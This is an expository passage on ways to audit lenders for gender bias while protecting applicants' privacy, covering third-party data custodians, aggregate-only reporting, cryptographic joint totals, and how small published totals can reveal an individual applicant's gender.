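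A third-party custodian can collect demographic data without letting the lender see any applicant's answers. The applicant sends her gender to the custodian with an application number, and the lender sends the same number with its decision. The custodian matches them and reports approval rates for women and men. American law leaves some room for this, since the US Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021) lets a lender authorise an independent third party to run a self-test.

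People have to trust a custodian's security and its independence, which may be doubtful if the lender pays its bills. They also have to accept that a good audit needs more than a record of decisions, because approval rates can't show whether women paid too much for their risk. The custodian also needs interest rates and repayments, and thieves would want that combined file more than the original list of genders. This is a serious drawback, given what British respondents said about data falling into the wrong hands.

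In aggregate-only analysis, the lender or the public sees only totals, not individual records, but someone usually still has to hold the records to add them up. Cryptographic methods can let two organisations calculate a joint total without showing each other their data, but people then have to trust software that very few of them could inspect. Respondents in the British experiment on prediction showed no clear preference for estimates about groups over estimates about identifiable individuals, so promising to release only totals may reassure people less than the designers of such analyses expect.

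Totals can also reveal an individual's data. If a lender learns on Monday that 41 of its 100 applicants are women, and on Tuesday that 42 of 101 are, it knows the gender of the person who applied in between. The usual precautions are to publish less often and to withhold figures for very small groups. But bias sometimes occurs in those small groups. In the Spanish microloan data, the widest gaps appeared among people under 25 who were married or raising children alone, and a lender with few such customers would have to leave them out of its published results.
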